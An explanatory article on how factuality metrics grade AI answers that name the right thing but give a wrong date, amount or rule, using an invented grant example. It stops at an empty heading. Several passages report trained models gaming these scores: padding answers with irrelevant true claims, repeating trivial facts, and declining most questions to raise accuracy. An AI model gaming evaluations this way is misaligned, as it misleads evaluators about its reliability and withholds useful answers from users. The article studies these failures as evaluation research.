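# Grading factual errors by consequence: when an AI names the right thing but gets its hours, price, date or eligibility rule wrong

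## What an attribute error is

Factuality evaluation measures how far an AI system's text agrees with the facts. Most current work concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs write fluently whether or not a statement is true, and researchers usually call their false or unsupported statements hallucinations. To measure hallucinations, graders commonly split an answer into claims, which are short statements they can check separately. Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that a trusted source supports. Factual recall is the share of the facts an answer should contain that it does contain.

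An attribute error occurs when an answer names the right thing, such as an office or benefit, but gives the wrong hour, price or deadline. Some questions people ask AI systems are practical, such as when an office opens or what a benefit's rules are, and governments have begun to build assistants to answer them, including GOV.UK Chat in Britain. Factual precision counts an attribute error as one false claim among many, however much it matters to the person who asked, so some researchers also grade errors by importance or harm.

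### Entity, attribute and value

A simple factual statement has three parts: the entity it is about, the attribute (the property in question), and the value it gives for that attribute. Databases of facts often store such statements as triples. *FactNet* (2026), a very large collection of such facts, records Albert Einstein's birthday as a subject (Einstein), a property (date of birth) and a value (14 March 1879).

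An attribute error is a claim that names the right entity and the right attribute but gives the wrong value. In a clear example from *Beyond Questions* (2026), a study of what language models know, a model gave Mikhail Pashnin's date of birth as 11 May 1986. The person, day and month are right, but the reference record gives the year as 1989.

A wrong entity is a different failure from an attribute error. Someone asks about one council's heating grant and gets the terms of the neighbouring council's, which may all be accurate. An invented entity does not exist; *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi's "famous airplane kick". An omission leaves something out. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues,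 2026), a study of how scientists judge AI answers about their own papers, treats incorrect answers as failures of precision and incomplete ones as failures of recall. The difference also matters to readers, because someone who gets a wrong closing date has no reason to look for the right one, while someone who gets no date knows to look.

The wrong value is often a true value that belongs somewhere else. *FactNet* includes a test that turned 2,000 stored facts into questions for language models. Of the wrong answers, 28% substituted one date for another, such as a death date for a birth date, and 24% gave a wrong number in the right unit. These two groups, about half of the wrong answers, are the plainest attribute errors. Another 34% confused related entities with similar names.

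### The grant example

In an invented example, a £2,000 grant closes to applications on 13 March, and someone asks an AI system whether they can get it and when they must apply by. It gives three different answers, each containing 20 claims. Sixteen of the claims are background. The other four are vital, meaning that nobody could answer the question without them: that the grant exists, who qualifies, how much it pays and when it closes.

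- Answer A gives the closing date as 31 March. Everything else in it is right.
- Answer B has all four vital claims right, but it gives the wrong founding year for the scheme and the wrong name for the minister who launched it.
- Answer C gives the closing date as 6 March. Everything else in it is right.

All four mistakes are attribute errors, including the one about the minister's name. In that case, the entity is the scheme, the attribute is who launched it, and the value is a person.

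### Where published taxonomies place it

An error taxonomy is a list of error types that annotators or a program use to label mistakes in a text. Most published taxonomies sort errors by the kind of word that is wrong (a name, a date, a number) and give less weight to the word's role in the statement. As a result, attribute errors are scattered across types, and the oldest taxonomy below has no type for them.

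Mishra and colleagues built that scheme for their detector, FAVA. Its six error types are entity, relation, contradictory sentence, invented, subjective and unverifiable. An entity error is one where changing a single entity makes the whole sentence correct. The researchers' example is a wrong birth date for Messi, 12 June instead of 24 June, so a date counts as an entity. Entity errors made up 48.3% of the errors annotators found in answers from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models, but that figure doesn't separate wrong names from wrong dates. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) still uses a single class for an "incorrect entity or value".

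Tan, Huang and Wu (2025), in *FRED*, adapted the FAVA scheme to finance, where wrong years and amounts are routine mistakes. They merged the invented, subjective and unverifiable types into one because they considered the criteria for these unclear, and they added temporal and numerical types. When they asked language models to plant labelled errors in a text, some models changed 2018 to 2017 and still labelled the change an entity error rather than a temporal one. Later schemes make similar distinctions. *SEVA* (2026), for example, has separate types for altered time references and for inflated or deflated numbers.

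Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTruthQA-4K*, classify wrong dates, numbers, entities and places as wrong factual values. Their collection of 4,000 Arabic questions and answers includes one about which surah, or chapter, of the Qur'an has two places of prostration. The model named the right surah but gave the verses as 18 and 29 instead of 18 and 77. Annotators marked only the "29" as wrong, but counted the answer as a hallucination although its main point was correct.

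Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the term "attribute error" in a narrower sense in *C-FAITH*, a Chinese benchmark of 60,702 questions. Their attribute class covers what a thing is made of, what it does or who qualifies for it. Dates and places go into a spatiotemporal class, and the wrong director for a real film is an entity error, although in three-part terms the film is the entity and the director is the value. Separating the classes revealed a difference that a single class would have hidden. GPT-4o was wrong on 35.7% of open-ended questions designed to draw out a spatiotemporal error, but on only 13.0% of those designed to draw out an attribute error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because questions about dates and names have one exact answer, so any slip counts, and because models tend to misremember times and places.

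*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) classifies errors by how they relate to knowledge. A "factual recall error" is a single wrong fact that introduces no invented entity. The paper's example is answering "Barcelona" when asked where Messi plays now, which was once true. The label also depends on the model's input. If the input had included the grant's web page, a wrong closing date would instead be a "contradiction with input content", which belongs to a different branch of the scheme.

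None of these papers discusses grants, but their definitions settle most of the labels:

| Scheme | Wrong closing date | Wrong grant amount |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Entity | Entity, by the same logic |
| Tan and colleagues | Temporal | Numerical |
| Zhang and colleagues | Spatiotemporal | Attribute, most likely |
| Xu and colleagues | Factual recall | Factual recall |
| *SEVA* | Temporal shift | Numerical exaggeration |
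| Bekhouche and colleagues | Date or temporal | Numeric |

Eligibility rules fit less well, because a rule is usually a sentence with conditions. Zhang and colleagues would call a wrong rule an attribute error. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about company filings, separates false statements about an entity's attributes or policies from false numbers and years, so a wrong rule and a wrong date would fall into different classes. Under Xu and colleagues' scheme, the label could change to "factual inference error" if the answer dropped one of the conditions.

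Annotators also agree less about an error's type than about its presence. In the FAVA study, they agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% of the time on the error's exact type. Bekhouche and colleagues report the same pattern using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. Kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer was hallucinated and 0.80 for the fine-grained type.

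### What the label leaves out

A type label describes the form of an error, not the harm it could cause. Under Tan and colleagues' scheme, the closing dates in Answers A and C and the founding year in Answer B are all temporal errors. But a reader who trusts Answer A may apply too late and lose £2,000, while a reader who trusts Answer C hurries for no reason. The wrong founding year in Answer B is unlikely to hurt anyone.

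Some researchers therefore record harm separately. *Mycelium* (2026), which compares error taxonomies across the field, describes one from 2023, HILT, that has numeric and temporal categories and grades severity on a separate scale. Medicine is a partial exception. *CuraView* (2026) groups seven types of error in clinical documents by risk, which makes sense where a type tends to carry a typical danger, as a false diagnosis does. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) goes further and defines a type of error by how the number is used. Its "threshold error" recommends the right action but gives the wrong cut-off for taking it, such as a blood pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80. This is an attribute error in a value that somebody will act on. None of the general-purpose schemes above has an equivalent class, and in public information the harm from one type of error varies widely, since a deadline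 and a founding year are both dates.

### Why readers miss it

Someone who asks for a grant's closing date can't tell from their own knowledge whether the answer is right. They can recognise the grant, and its correct name makes the answer look checked. A wrong date also has the same form as the right one. In an example from *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), a model gave the ZIP code of Ronkonkoma, New York, as 11777 instead of 11779, and an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) accepted it. People make such errors too, and professional checking misses some of them. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examines 234 published corrections in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, of which 79 concerned a number.

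The closest experimental test is *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023). It asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars by the ratio of cargo space to length, using either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. The last pair included a Toyota 4Runner. The tool had the right car and the right unit, but it tended to report the cargo space with the rear seats up when the task called for seats down. Only 47% of the people using the tool chose correctly, against 93% of those using ordinary search. The figure was abnormally small for a large car, but none of the participants who saw it asked about it again. Afterwards, the two groups rated their results as about equally reliable.

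GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but the finding is about readers, and a second experiment with 120 people supports it. Without any warning, 26% chose correctly on the difficult pair. This rose to 53% when the tool highlighted in red the figures the model had low confidence in, and to 58% when it also marked high-confidence figures in green. Many of those who saw a highlighted figure went back and checked. A smaller study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), suggests the same, though from very few cases. In it, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT's help, and where ChatGPT was wrong, their final answer matched it nine times and differed four times. They said that its explanations and sources had affected how much they relied on it.

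Knowing the subject helps readers notice wrong details, but unevenly. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had ten scientists judge AI answers about papers the scientists had written. Without prompting, eight noticed answers that had the broad concepts right and the details wrong. Only one noticed false details in a citation, and that was by chance, because the scientist's own name was wrong. With a checklist, eight noticed them according to the paper's table, although its text lists only five. Psychologists have long known of a similar effect. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* recounts an experiment in which people were asked questions such as how many animals Moses took on the Ark. They gave the expected answer ("two") 52.3% of the time, even though they knew the story was about Noah. The parallel is loose because the swapped detail is a name, but those people at least had the right answer in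 memory, unlike the reader of Answer A.

Software has the same trouble. Xu and colleagues scored their detector by F1, a mark out of 100 that is high only when a detector catches most errors and raises few false alarms. It scored 81.5 on invented entities but only 35.9 on factual recall errors, many of which it passed as correct. Adding a retrieved Wikipedia passage raised the first score to 98.0 and the second only to 37.8. This is probably because a search for an invented name finds nothing, which is a clue, whereas a search for a real grant finds plenty, and the detector still has to locate the line with the date. When the right line is available, the task can be easy. In a check reported in *Beyond Questions*, researchers took 3,065 facts from Wikipedia and replaced each value with one belonging to another entity; a judge that could look up evidence accepted only 2.2% of the altered facts.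 But those swaps were crude. Another person's birth date usually differs in day, month and year, while 31 March differs from 13 March only in the order of two digits.

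## How claim-counting metrics score a wrong attribute

Most automatic scores for long answers come from a procedure called "decompose-then-verify". A program splits the answer into claims, looks up evidence for each, labels each claim as supported or unsupported, and averages the labels, giving every claim the same weight. The earlier steps also affect the score because they determine how many claims are averaged and whether the checker detects a wrong date.

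### The formulas

Suppose an answer contains N claims and the evidence supports S of them. Factual precision is then:

P = S ÷ N

Precision alone favours short answers, since a model that states one safe fact scores 100%. Some metrics therefore add a rough measure of recall. They set a number K of supported claims that a full answer ought to contain, and any answer that reaches K gets full marks:

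R = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K combines the two as a harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower figure:

F1@K = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

R is a weaker test than true factual recall because it rises with the number of true claims, regardless of which facts they cover. An answer can therefore leave out the closing date and still get a perfect R.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

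Most later work builds on the metric introduced in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to check the results against Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit to grade, because ChatGPT's held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. The researchers cut each biography into claims, which they called "atomic facts", and gave each a yes-or-no label for whether Wikipedia supported it. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. The scoring method is still in use, though those systems are obsolete.

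Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind FActScore: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a given fact, the source doesn't contradict itself, and every fact in an answer is equally important. Biographies fit the third assumption fairly well, because readers rarely stand to lose money over one wrong line. Attribute errors were still common. Of 30 PerplexityAI errors the researchers examined, a third contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence on a specific word, such as a name, number or date. One biography dated Glover Teixeira's American citizenship to November 2023 instead of November 2020. PerplexityAI's answers averaged about 41 facts, so an error like that lowered an average answer's score by about two and a half points.

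SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) followed in 2024. It checks claims against Google Search instead of Wikipedia and introduced F1@K. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) describe SAFE's splitting stage as three steps: extract the claims, rewrite them to make clear who or what words like "he" refer to, and drop any that seem irrelevant. They found that the last step also removed claims worth checking.

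Their own metric, VeriScore, extracts only claims that can be checked against evidence, and keeps details such as time and place inside the claim. It then runs a Google search for each claim, and a language model compares the claim with up to ten results. A claim counts as supported only if the results support every part of it. Three annotators compared the claims extracted by the two methods and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time.

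K has a large effect on the final score. *HalluLens* (2025) reports SAFE results for GPT-4 Turbo of 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models compared, so a model's score depends partly on how much the others write.

### What the successors changed

Most newer metrics are faster, cheaper or better at checking, but still count every claim equally. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains a small model to extract and check all the claims in about one pass. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, restates the equal-weight assumption. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses a checker that links claims and evidence in a network and calculates the probability that each claim is true, then puts the results into the same three formulas.

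The 2024 metrics are also still in use. *ElementCheck* (August 2026) includes SAFE and VeriScore among its baselines, along with VeriFastScore and another speed-up, FaStFact. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main metric and runs it with GPT-5. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) uses VeriScore to compare five methods of training models to be more factual.

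A few researchers have moved away from equal weights. *MAD-Fact* (2025) gives a fact more weight the more often it appears in the output of a group of strong models. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, weight recall by importance but leave precision as the unweighted share of correct claims, so a wrong closing date lowers precision as much as a wrong founding year. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) objects to treating an answer as a flat list of true-or-false checks, and regards importance weights as one extra feature of the same list.

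### Scoring the grant example

Answers A and C each have one wrong claim out of 20, and Answer B has two. With K set at 15, all three have more than enough supported claims for full recall, so their scores depend only on precision.

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | F1@15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: closing date too late | 19 of 20 | 95% | 0.974 |
| B: wrong founding year and minister | 18 of 20 | 90% | 0.947 |
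| C: closing date too early | 19 of 20 | 95% | 0.974 |
| A with 20 more true background claims | 39 of 40 | 97.5% | 0.987 |
| A with the closing date left out | 19 of 19 | 100% | 1.000 |

Answer B comes last because it has two errors, even though it is the only one of the original three with every vital claim right. The serious error in Answer A scores the same as the much milder one in Answer C. The metrics produce these results by design, since they measure how often an answer is wrong.

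In the bottom row, deleting the wrong date raises precision to 100%, and the reader is better off without that date. But deleting the *right* date from Answer B would lower its precision slightly, from 18 out of 20 to 17 out of 19, about the same penalty as deleting any other true claim.

### How length dilutes an error

The fourth row of the table is Answer A with some history of the scheme added. The reader still misses the deadline, but the error now lowers the score by 2.5 points instead of 5. Recall can make the effect much larger. If the other models in the comparison write longer answers and K is 40, Answer A has an F1@K of only 0.633 because it has 19 supported claims, while the padded version scores 0.975.

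A wrong fact lowers the score less in a longer answer, and real answers vary widely in length. In Min and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's biographies averaged about 61 facts, while Alpaca, a small open model, averaged about 17. At those lengths, one wrong date would take 1.6 points off GPT-4's score and nearly 6 off Alpaca's. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) falsified the most important fact in thousands of answers, and the average FActScore fell by only five or six points.

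Even uninformative padding can raise the score. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating ten times that Biden is a human. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text could easily exceed 80% precision while conveying almost nothing.

Their remedy is a filter between splitting and checking. It drops any claim that follows from another and, among the rest, favours informative claims, meaning those a reader couldn't have guessed from platitudes such as "this person exists". The filter would strip empty padding from Answer A but would probably keep 20 separate facts about the scheme's history, because they are informative. Informativeness is also a poor guide to which error will hurt someone, since a founding year is about as hard to guess as a closing date.

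Dilution matters more when developers train models to maximize these scores. Amatya and colleagues examined FactGRPO, a training method whose reward includes the term S ÷ (1 + N). Answer A would score 0.905 on that term, and its padded version 0.951. When they reproduced the method, 36% of the biographies the trained model wrote contained claims that were supported but irrelevant to the request. Across the methods that gave long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points.

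### How splitting changes an error's weight

An error's weight also depends on how the program divides the text into claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) applied several splitting methods to the same biographies and counted the claims that faithfully reflected the original sentences. The coarsest method produced 20.0 such claims per biography and the finest 42.3. An error confined to one claim would count for about 5% of the score under the coarsest method and 2.4% under the finest. The biographies' FActScores also changed with the method.

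Naming the entity produces easy marks. From one sentence about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on St Helena, SAFE extracted four overlapping claims, the first of which was that Longwood House is a place. A splitter like that could turn "The grant closes to applications on 31 March" into five claims:

- The scheme is a grant.
- The grant takes applications.
- Applications are open for a limited time.
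- The grant has a closing date.
- The closing date is 31 March.

Four of these are true, so Answer A now has 24 claims and scores 95.8%. VeriScore would more likely keep the sentence as one false claim, which leaves the score at 95%.

Overlapping claims can also count one error several times. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues noticed that FActScore's own splitter tends to produce claims that repeat earlier ones and add a detail. Suppose it produces "The grant closes on 31 March", then "The grant closes to applications on 31 March", then "The £2,000 grant closes to applications on 31 March". All three are false, and Answer A's score drops to 19 out of 22, or 86.4%. If the splitter did not repeat Answer B's errors, Answer A would now rank below Answer B, which is the right order for the applicant, but only by accident.

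In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) criticize VeriScore for marking a whole claim false because of one wrong year when most of it is right. They give partial credit by storing a claim as a core statement plus qualifiers such as time or place, and counting each part as one unit. "The grant closes to applications" could be the core and "31 March" the qualifier, in which case Answer A would get 20 units out of 21, or 95.2%.

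Partial credit seems fair for a population figure with the wrong year attached, but it is too generous for a grant deadline, because the applicant already knows that the grant closes and needs the date. Liu and colleagues tested the method on 157 biographies, and its scores came slightly closer to human scores than VeriScore's did. But the human scores were also the share of facts that were supported, with every fact weighted equally, so the test can't show whether partial credit suits an answer that somebody will act on.

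### When the checker misses the error

The calculations so far assume that the checker labels every claim correctly. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, found good reason to doubt that. They tested five automatic checkers, which decide whether a document fully supports a claim, on 11 collections of human-labelled examples. Two checkers had almost the same average accuracy, 77.4% for an open model called Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and 76.2% for GPT-4 Turbo, but they often flagged different claims. On five of 14 datasets (the 11 collections, with one split into its four parts), they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged.

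Godbole and Jia's most relevant result for attribute errors is that, in summaries and long-form answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared most of their wording with the source. A wrong closing date is often this kind of claim, a line from the grant's own web page with the digits changed. If a checker misses Answer A's date half the time, the answer scores 100% on those runs and 95% on the others, an average of 97.5%. Newer models are probably better checkers than the ones in this study, but it isn't safe to assume so for a new kind of text without testing them on it, as Godbole and Jia also advise.

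The mistakes also affected comparisons between AI systems. The researchers tested whether each checker could correctly tell if two systems' error rates differed significantly. GPT-4 Turbo was wrong on 26% of pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on 20%, either finding a difference where there was none or missing a real one. No checker ranked a significantly worse system above a better one.

A checker can also get the average score about right even when it mislabels individual facts. Min and colleagues compared several automatic checkers with their human annotators. As a checker, ChatGPT judged individual facts better than one built on a small Llama model, but it tended to accept false ones, which made the overall score too high. The Llama checker's mistakes largely cancelled out, so its overall scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were within 1.4 points of the human ones. Even labelling facts at random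 came within 9 points for those two systems. A checker whose errors cancel out can be adequate for ranking models, but it is little help to someone who wants to know whether a particular date is wrong.

The labels also lose information. Song and colleagues' annotators checked 320 claims against search results and found that 55% were supported, 2.8% contradicted the evidence, and the rest were inconclusive. Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore groups them with inconclusive claims as "unsupported". A closing date that the official page contradicts therefore gets the same label as a true detail that no search result mentions.

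### Testing the metrics on damaged answers

One way to test a metric is to add known amounts of error to a correct answer and check whether the score falls accordingly. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues did this in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, a 2025 paper from the French research institute EURECOM, using 100 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came with a reference answer of a few sentences. A language model paraphrased that answer to make level 0, then added errors in four stages, which gave 500 answers. In the paper's example, about American independence, 4 July 1776 becomes 5 August 1776 at level 1 and 5 August 1781 at level 2. The later levels keep those errors and add more.

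The researchers compared three kinds of metric. The first, the factual correctness score in the widely used evaluation toolkit RAGAS, splits both the answer and the reference into claims and matches them. The second was a cheaper version that matches the claims using a separate model trained to recognise when one statement follows from another. The third was an LLM judge that scored the whole answer directly, and the researchers tried six models as the judge.

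They measured success with two correlations. Pearson's measures how closely the scores follow a straight line as errors increase, and Kendall's shows whether the scores put the five levels in the right order. A perfect result on either is −1 because scores should fall as errors rise.

| Metric | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Cheaper claim-matching version (two models) | −0.82 and −0.83 | −0.96 and −0.94 |
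| LLM judges (six models) | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |

Claim counting clearly performed best. The average RAGAS score fell from 1 at level 0 to about 0.2 at level 4, which matches the roughly 20% of facts that the procedure leaves intact. So these metrics can detect wrong dates, at least when they have a correct reference answer.

The test doesn't show that the metrics can tell a harmful error from a harmless one, because each stage deliberately mixes important and unimportant details. The levels therefore differ mainly in how many errors they contain, which favors metrics that count errors.

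In the independence example, the question was which country the United States won its independence from. The answers at levels 1 to 3 have wrong dates and other false details but still say that the colonies were no longer under British rule. "British" becomes "Spanish" only at level 4, the last level. The person who asked therefore gets the right answer at the first three levels, but a metric has to lower the score at every level to do well. Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes leave the core of an answer untouched, and say they don't know how often this happens. The LLM judges may have done poorly partly because they gave credit for a correct main point, though the study didn't test this. It can't be the whole explanation, since one of the judges also marked down correct answers.

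### Short-answer benchmarks

Dilution disappears if the question covers only the attribute. SimpleQA, a 2024 benchmark of short factual questions, works this way. A language model compares each answer with a reference and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A benchmark of this kind would replace the general question about the grant with "When does the grant close?" Answers A and C would score zero and Answer B would get full marks, reversing their order under claim counting. A and C would still tie, because the mark doesn't record the direction of the error.

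The "not attempted" mark separates a wrong value from a missing one, but how much this matters depends on the summary figure. Amatya and colleagues report accuracy over all questions, accuracy over attempted questions, and the harmonic mean of the two. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the other 40 wrongly, all three figures are 60%. If it declines to answer those 40 instead, its overall accuracy is still 60%, but its accuracy on attempted questions rises to 100% and the harmonic mean rises to 75%.

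Excluding refusals creates a different problem, because a model can raise its score by declining to answer. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, raised a model's SimpleQA score from 2.0 to 5.7. They found that the trained model declined to answer most of the questions, and that its score rose because the metric excluded refusals.

Short questions also can't show what a model does in a long answer, where it could get a date wrong that it gives correctly when asked directly. Someone has to think of each attribute in advance and write a question about it, but in ordinary use a model may include a closing date that nobody asked for. Min and colleagues found that facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning, and warned against judging models on short answers alone.

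### The case for equal weights

Equal weights have lasted partly because they are simple and anyone with the list of labels can recompute the score. Min and colleagues chose yes-or-no labels because the "partial support" label used in earlier studies is open to interpretation and can lead annotators to disagree. With their scheme, pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on the AI system.

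Weighting claims would raise the harder question of who decides what matters. The founding year in Answer B doesn't matter to an applicant but could be the main point for someone writing a history of the scheme. A plain count needs no assumption about which of them is reading. Jiang and colleagues suggest uniform weights as the fallback when nothing is known about the user's needs. Even Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, who argue for taking importance into account, say it isn't clear where the weights should come from.

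Equal weights may also do less harm when they are used to compare models over thousands of answers. A model that makes fewer errors overall should make fewer serious ones, as long as it gets important and unimportant claims wrong at similar rates. That condition is doubtful for practical questions. In Min and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people it described became more obscure. The closing date of a small grant is probably more obscure than the name of the minister who launched it, so the important claims could well be the ones most likely to be wrong.

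A plain count still involves judgment, because someone has to choose the splitter, the evidence source, the value of K and the model that checks the claims. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the evidence source, K or the checker moved the scores more than any of the five training methods did. Others can reproduce a score only if it is published with these choices. Min and colleagues recommend also publishing the average number of facts per answer and the share of refusals. A reader who knows the number of claims can work out that a score of 95% on a 20-claim answer means one claim is false, but not whether that claim is the deadline.

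## Deciding whether a value is wrong

Graders have to decide whether an answer contains an error before they can judge how serious the error is. Answer A is an easy case, because 31 March is not 13 March. But real answers also round figures, name a month instead of a day, repeat last year's rules or state a rule that holds only for some people. Graders must choose how to mark these answers, and their choices can change a model's score.

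### Near misses in numbers and times

The strictest rule is exact match, which compares the text of two answers and can reject a correct value because of its format. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) had a second person answer 44 calculation questions about Indian financial regulations, and a string-matching program scored eight of the answers as different from the reference. Pall checked all eight by hand and found that the values or conclusions agreed every time. The answers differed only in details such as the currency symbol or the amount of working.

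Many benchmarks therefore compare the numbers themselves and allow a margin. The usual measure is relative error:

Relative error = |given value − true value| ÷ |true value|

Benchmarks differ in how much numerical error they allow. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark for business use in which 99% of the answers are numerical, allows none by default, so an answer of 543.1 million fails if the true figure is 543 million. *DailyReport* (2026), which tests search agents on everyday questions, would probably accept that answer, because its instructions permit rounding when two figures have different numbers of digits. *SleuthBench* (2026), on finding patterns in data tables, allows 5% error, and *NuclearQAv2* (2026), on nuclear science, allows 15%.

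A percentage margin works well for measurements but poorly for many values in public information. The table below applies three margins to invented mistakes, with the closing time counted in hours since midnight.

| Mistake | Relative error | 1% margin | 5% margin | 15% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding year 1998 given as 2008 | 0.5% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| £2,000 grant given as £2,050 | 2.5% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
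| 4.30pm closing time given as 5pm | 3.0% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| £30,000 income limit given as £31,000 | 3.3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Some graders avoid this by setting the margin by the type of value. *Evaluating Open-Weight LLMs for Turkish Domain Documents Under Retrieval and Hardware Constraints* (2026) requires exact years and whole-number counts but allows a small margin for ratios, percentages and rounded decimals.

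*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a corrected version of the SimpleQA benchmark, includes an acceptable range in each numerical reference answer. It requires an exact match for counts up to 50 and for values that are exact by nature. Otherwise it generally allows a margin of about 1% for figures up to 10,000 and about 5% above that. Of the 201 numerical answers the researchers sorted, 89 needed an exact match. A scheme's £30,000 income limit would get a 5% margin based on size alone, but it belongs with the exact values because the scheme's rules fix it.

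Too narrow a margin can hide the difference between a trivial error and a serious one. When *WirelessBench* (2026), a benchmark of wireless-network problems, cut its margin to 0.1%, GPT-4o's score fell from 68.0% to 51.8%. Many of its close answers now counted as wrong, just like answers in the wrong unit.

If the margin is too wide, the grader accepts wrong answers. *MedPhysBench* (2026) simulated 97 specific mistakes in medical physics calculations. The grader rejected the answer 71% to 100% of the time when a mistake typically moved the result by at least twice the margin, but at most 48% of the time when it typically moved the result by less than the margin. In one type of calibration, the grader never caught the omission of either of two correction factors. A percentage margin also treats values above and below the truth alike, although a small error in one direction can do far more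 harm than one in the other.

*SleuthBench* marks an answer "partial" when it names the right column of a table but gives a value outside the margin, a mistake similar to an attribute error. The mark doesn't affect the score, because only fully correct answers count toward accuracy.

### Coarse but true answers

"The grant closes in March" is true, but the applicant needs to know the day. A claim-counting metric would mark the sentence as supported, so Answer A would score 20 out of 20 if it gave the deadline as "in March" instead of "31 March".

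Haas and colleagues treat vague answers differently. In one example from their instructions to the LLM judge, a paper has about 120,000 citations and the acceptable range is 118,000 to 122,000. "113k" is incorrect, but "more than 50k" counts as not attempted, because it neither confirms nor contradicts the true figure. By the same reasoning, if the true date were in March, "in March" would count as not attempted and "in April" as incorrect.

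The instructions are less clear about approximate answers. "100k" counts as incorrect but "around 100k" counts as not attempted, so a model could avoid an incorrect grade by adding "around". Yet an answer that commits to a wrong value is also incorrect, even if it is hedged with "I think". A judge could reasonably grade a wrong answer of "around 31 March" as either incorrect or not attempted, though an applicant might well plan by that date.

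Whether a value is wrong depends heavily on how precise the question is. The judge requires only the information requested in the question, so "San Francisco" is enough even when the reference answer is "San Francisco, California". Haas and colleagues also found questions whose reference dates were more or less specific than the question required, and corrected them. For the grant example, "By what day must I apply?" is likewise a better test question than "When does it close?"

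Another approach is to store several true answers at different levels of detail and give less credit to the vaguer ones. "13 March" might get full marks, "mid-March" half and "this spring" almost none. That works for general knowledge, but the usefulness of a vague deadline depends on when someone reads it. "In March" leaves someone reading in January plenty of time to check the exact day, but it is nearly useless to someone reading on 12 March.

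### Values that change

Some wrong answers were once right. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* describes a chatbot that gave £7,500 as the threshold above which British political parties must declare a donation. The government had raised the threshold to £11,180 in November 2023. The consumer organisation Which? found that Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. In the same test, however, ChatGPT recommended a savings product that had never existed.

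To tell an outdated answer from an invented one, a grader needs a history of the value as well as its current state. The check then has three steps:

1. Find the value in force on the day the model answered. If the answer matches, it is correct.
2. If not, compare the answer with earlier values. A match suggests that it is outdated.
3. If it matches none of them, the model has made the value up or taken it from somewhere else.

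If last year's grant closed on 31 March, Answer A is probably outdated. If it didn't, the model may have swapped the digits. The harm is the same either way, but the developer has a different fault to fix. An outdated date suggests an old web page or old training data, whereas a model could swap digits even when it was given the right page.

Test designers can keep an answer from changing by specifying the date in the question. One question in *SimpleQA Verified* asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, which will always have the same answer. The citation example in the judge's instructions has no date, so its acceptable range will be wrong once the paper gains a few thousand more citations.

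Haas and colleagues also removed questions on which sources clearly disagreed, and numerical questions on which sources differed by more than 5%. This suits a test of general knowledge. But sources often disagree about a grant or a tax rate because one of them is out of date, so the same filter would remove many of the cases most important to a test of practical information.

Pall's benchmark, which draws on Indian regulations issued between 1992 and 2026, keeps such cases. Many of the regulations amend earlier ones, and some questions ask which version of a rule was in force at a given time. Models averaged 77.8% on the group that includes these questions, compared with 84.0% on questions about what a rule says. Both figures come from string matching, so differences in format may explain part of the gap.

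### Rules that depend on the person

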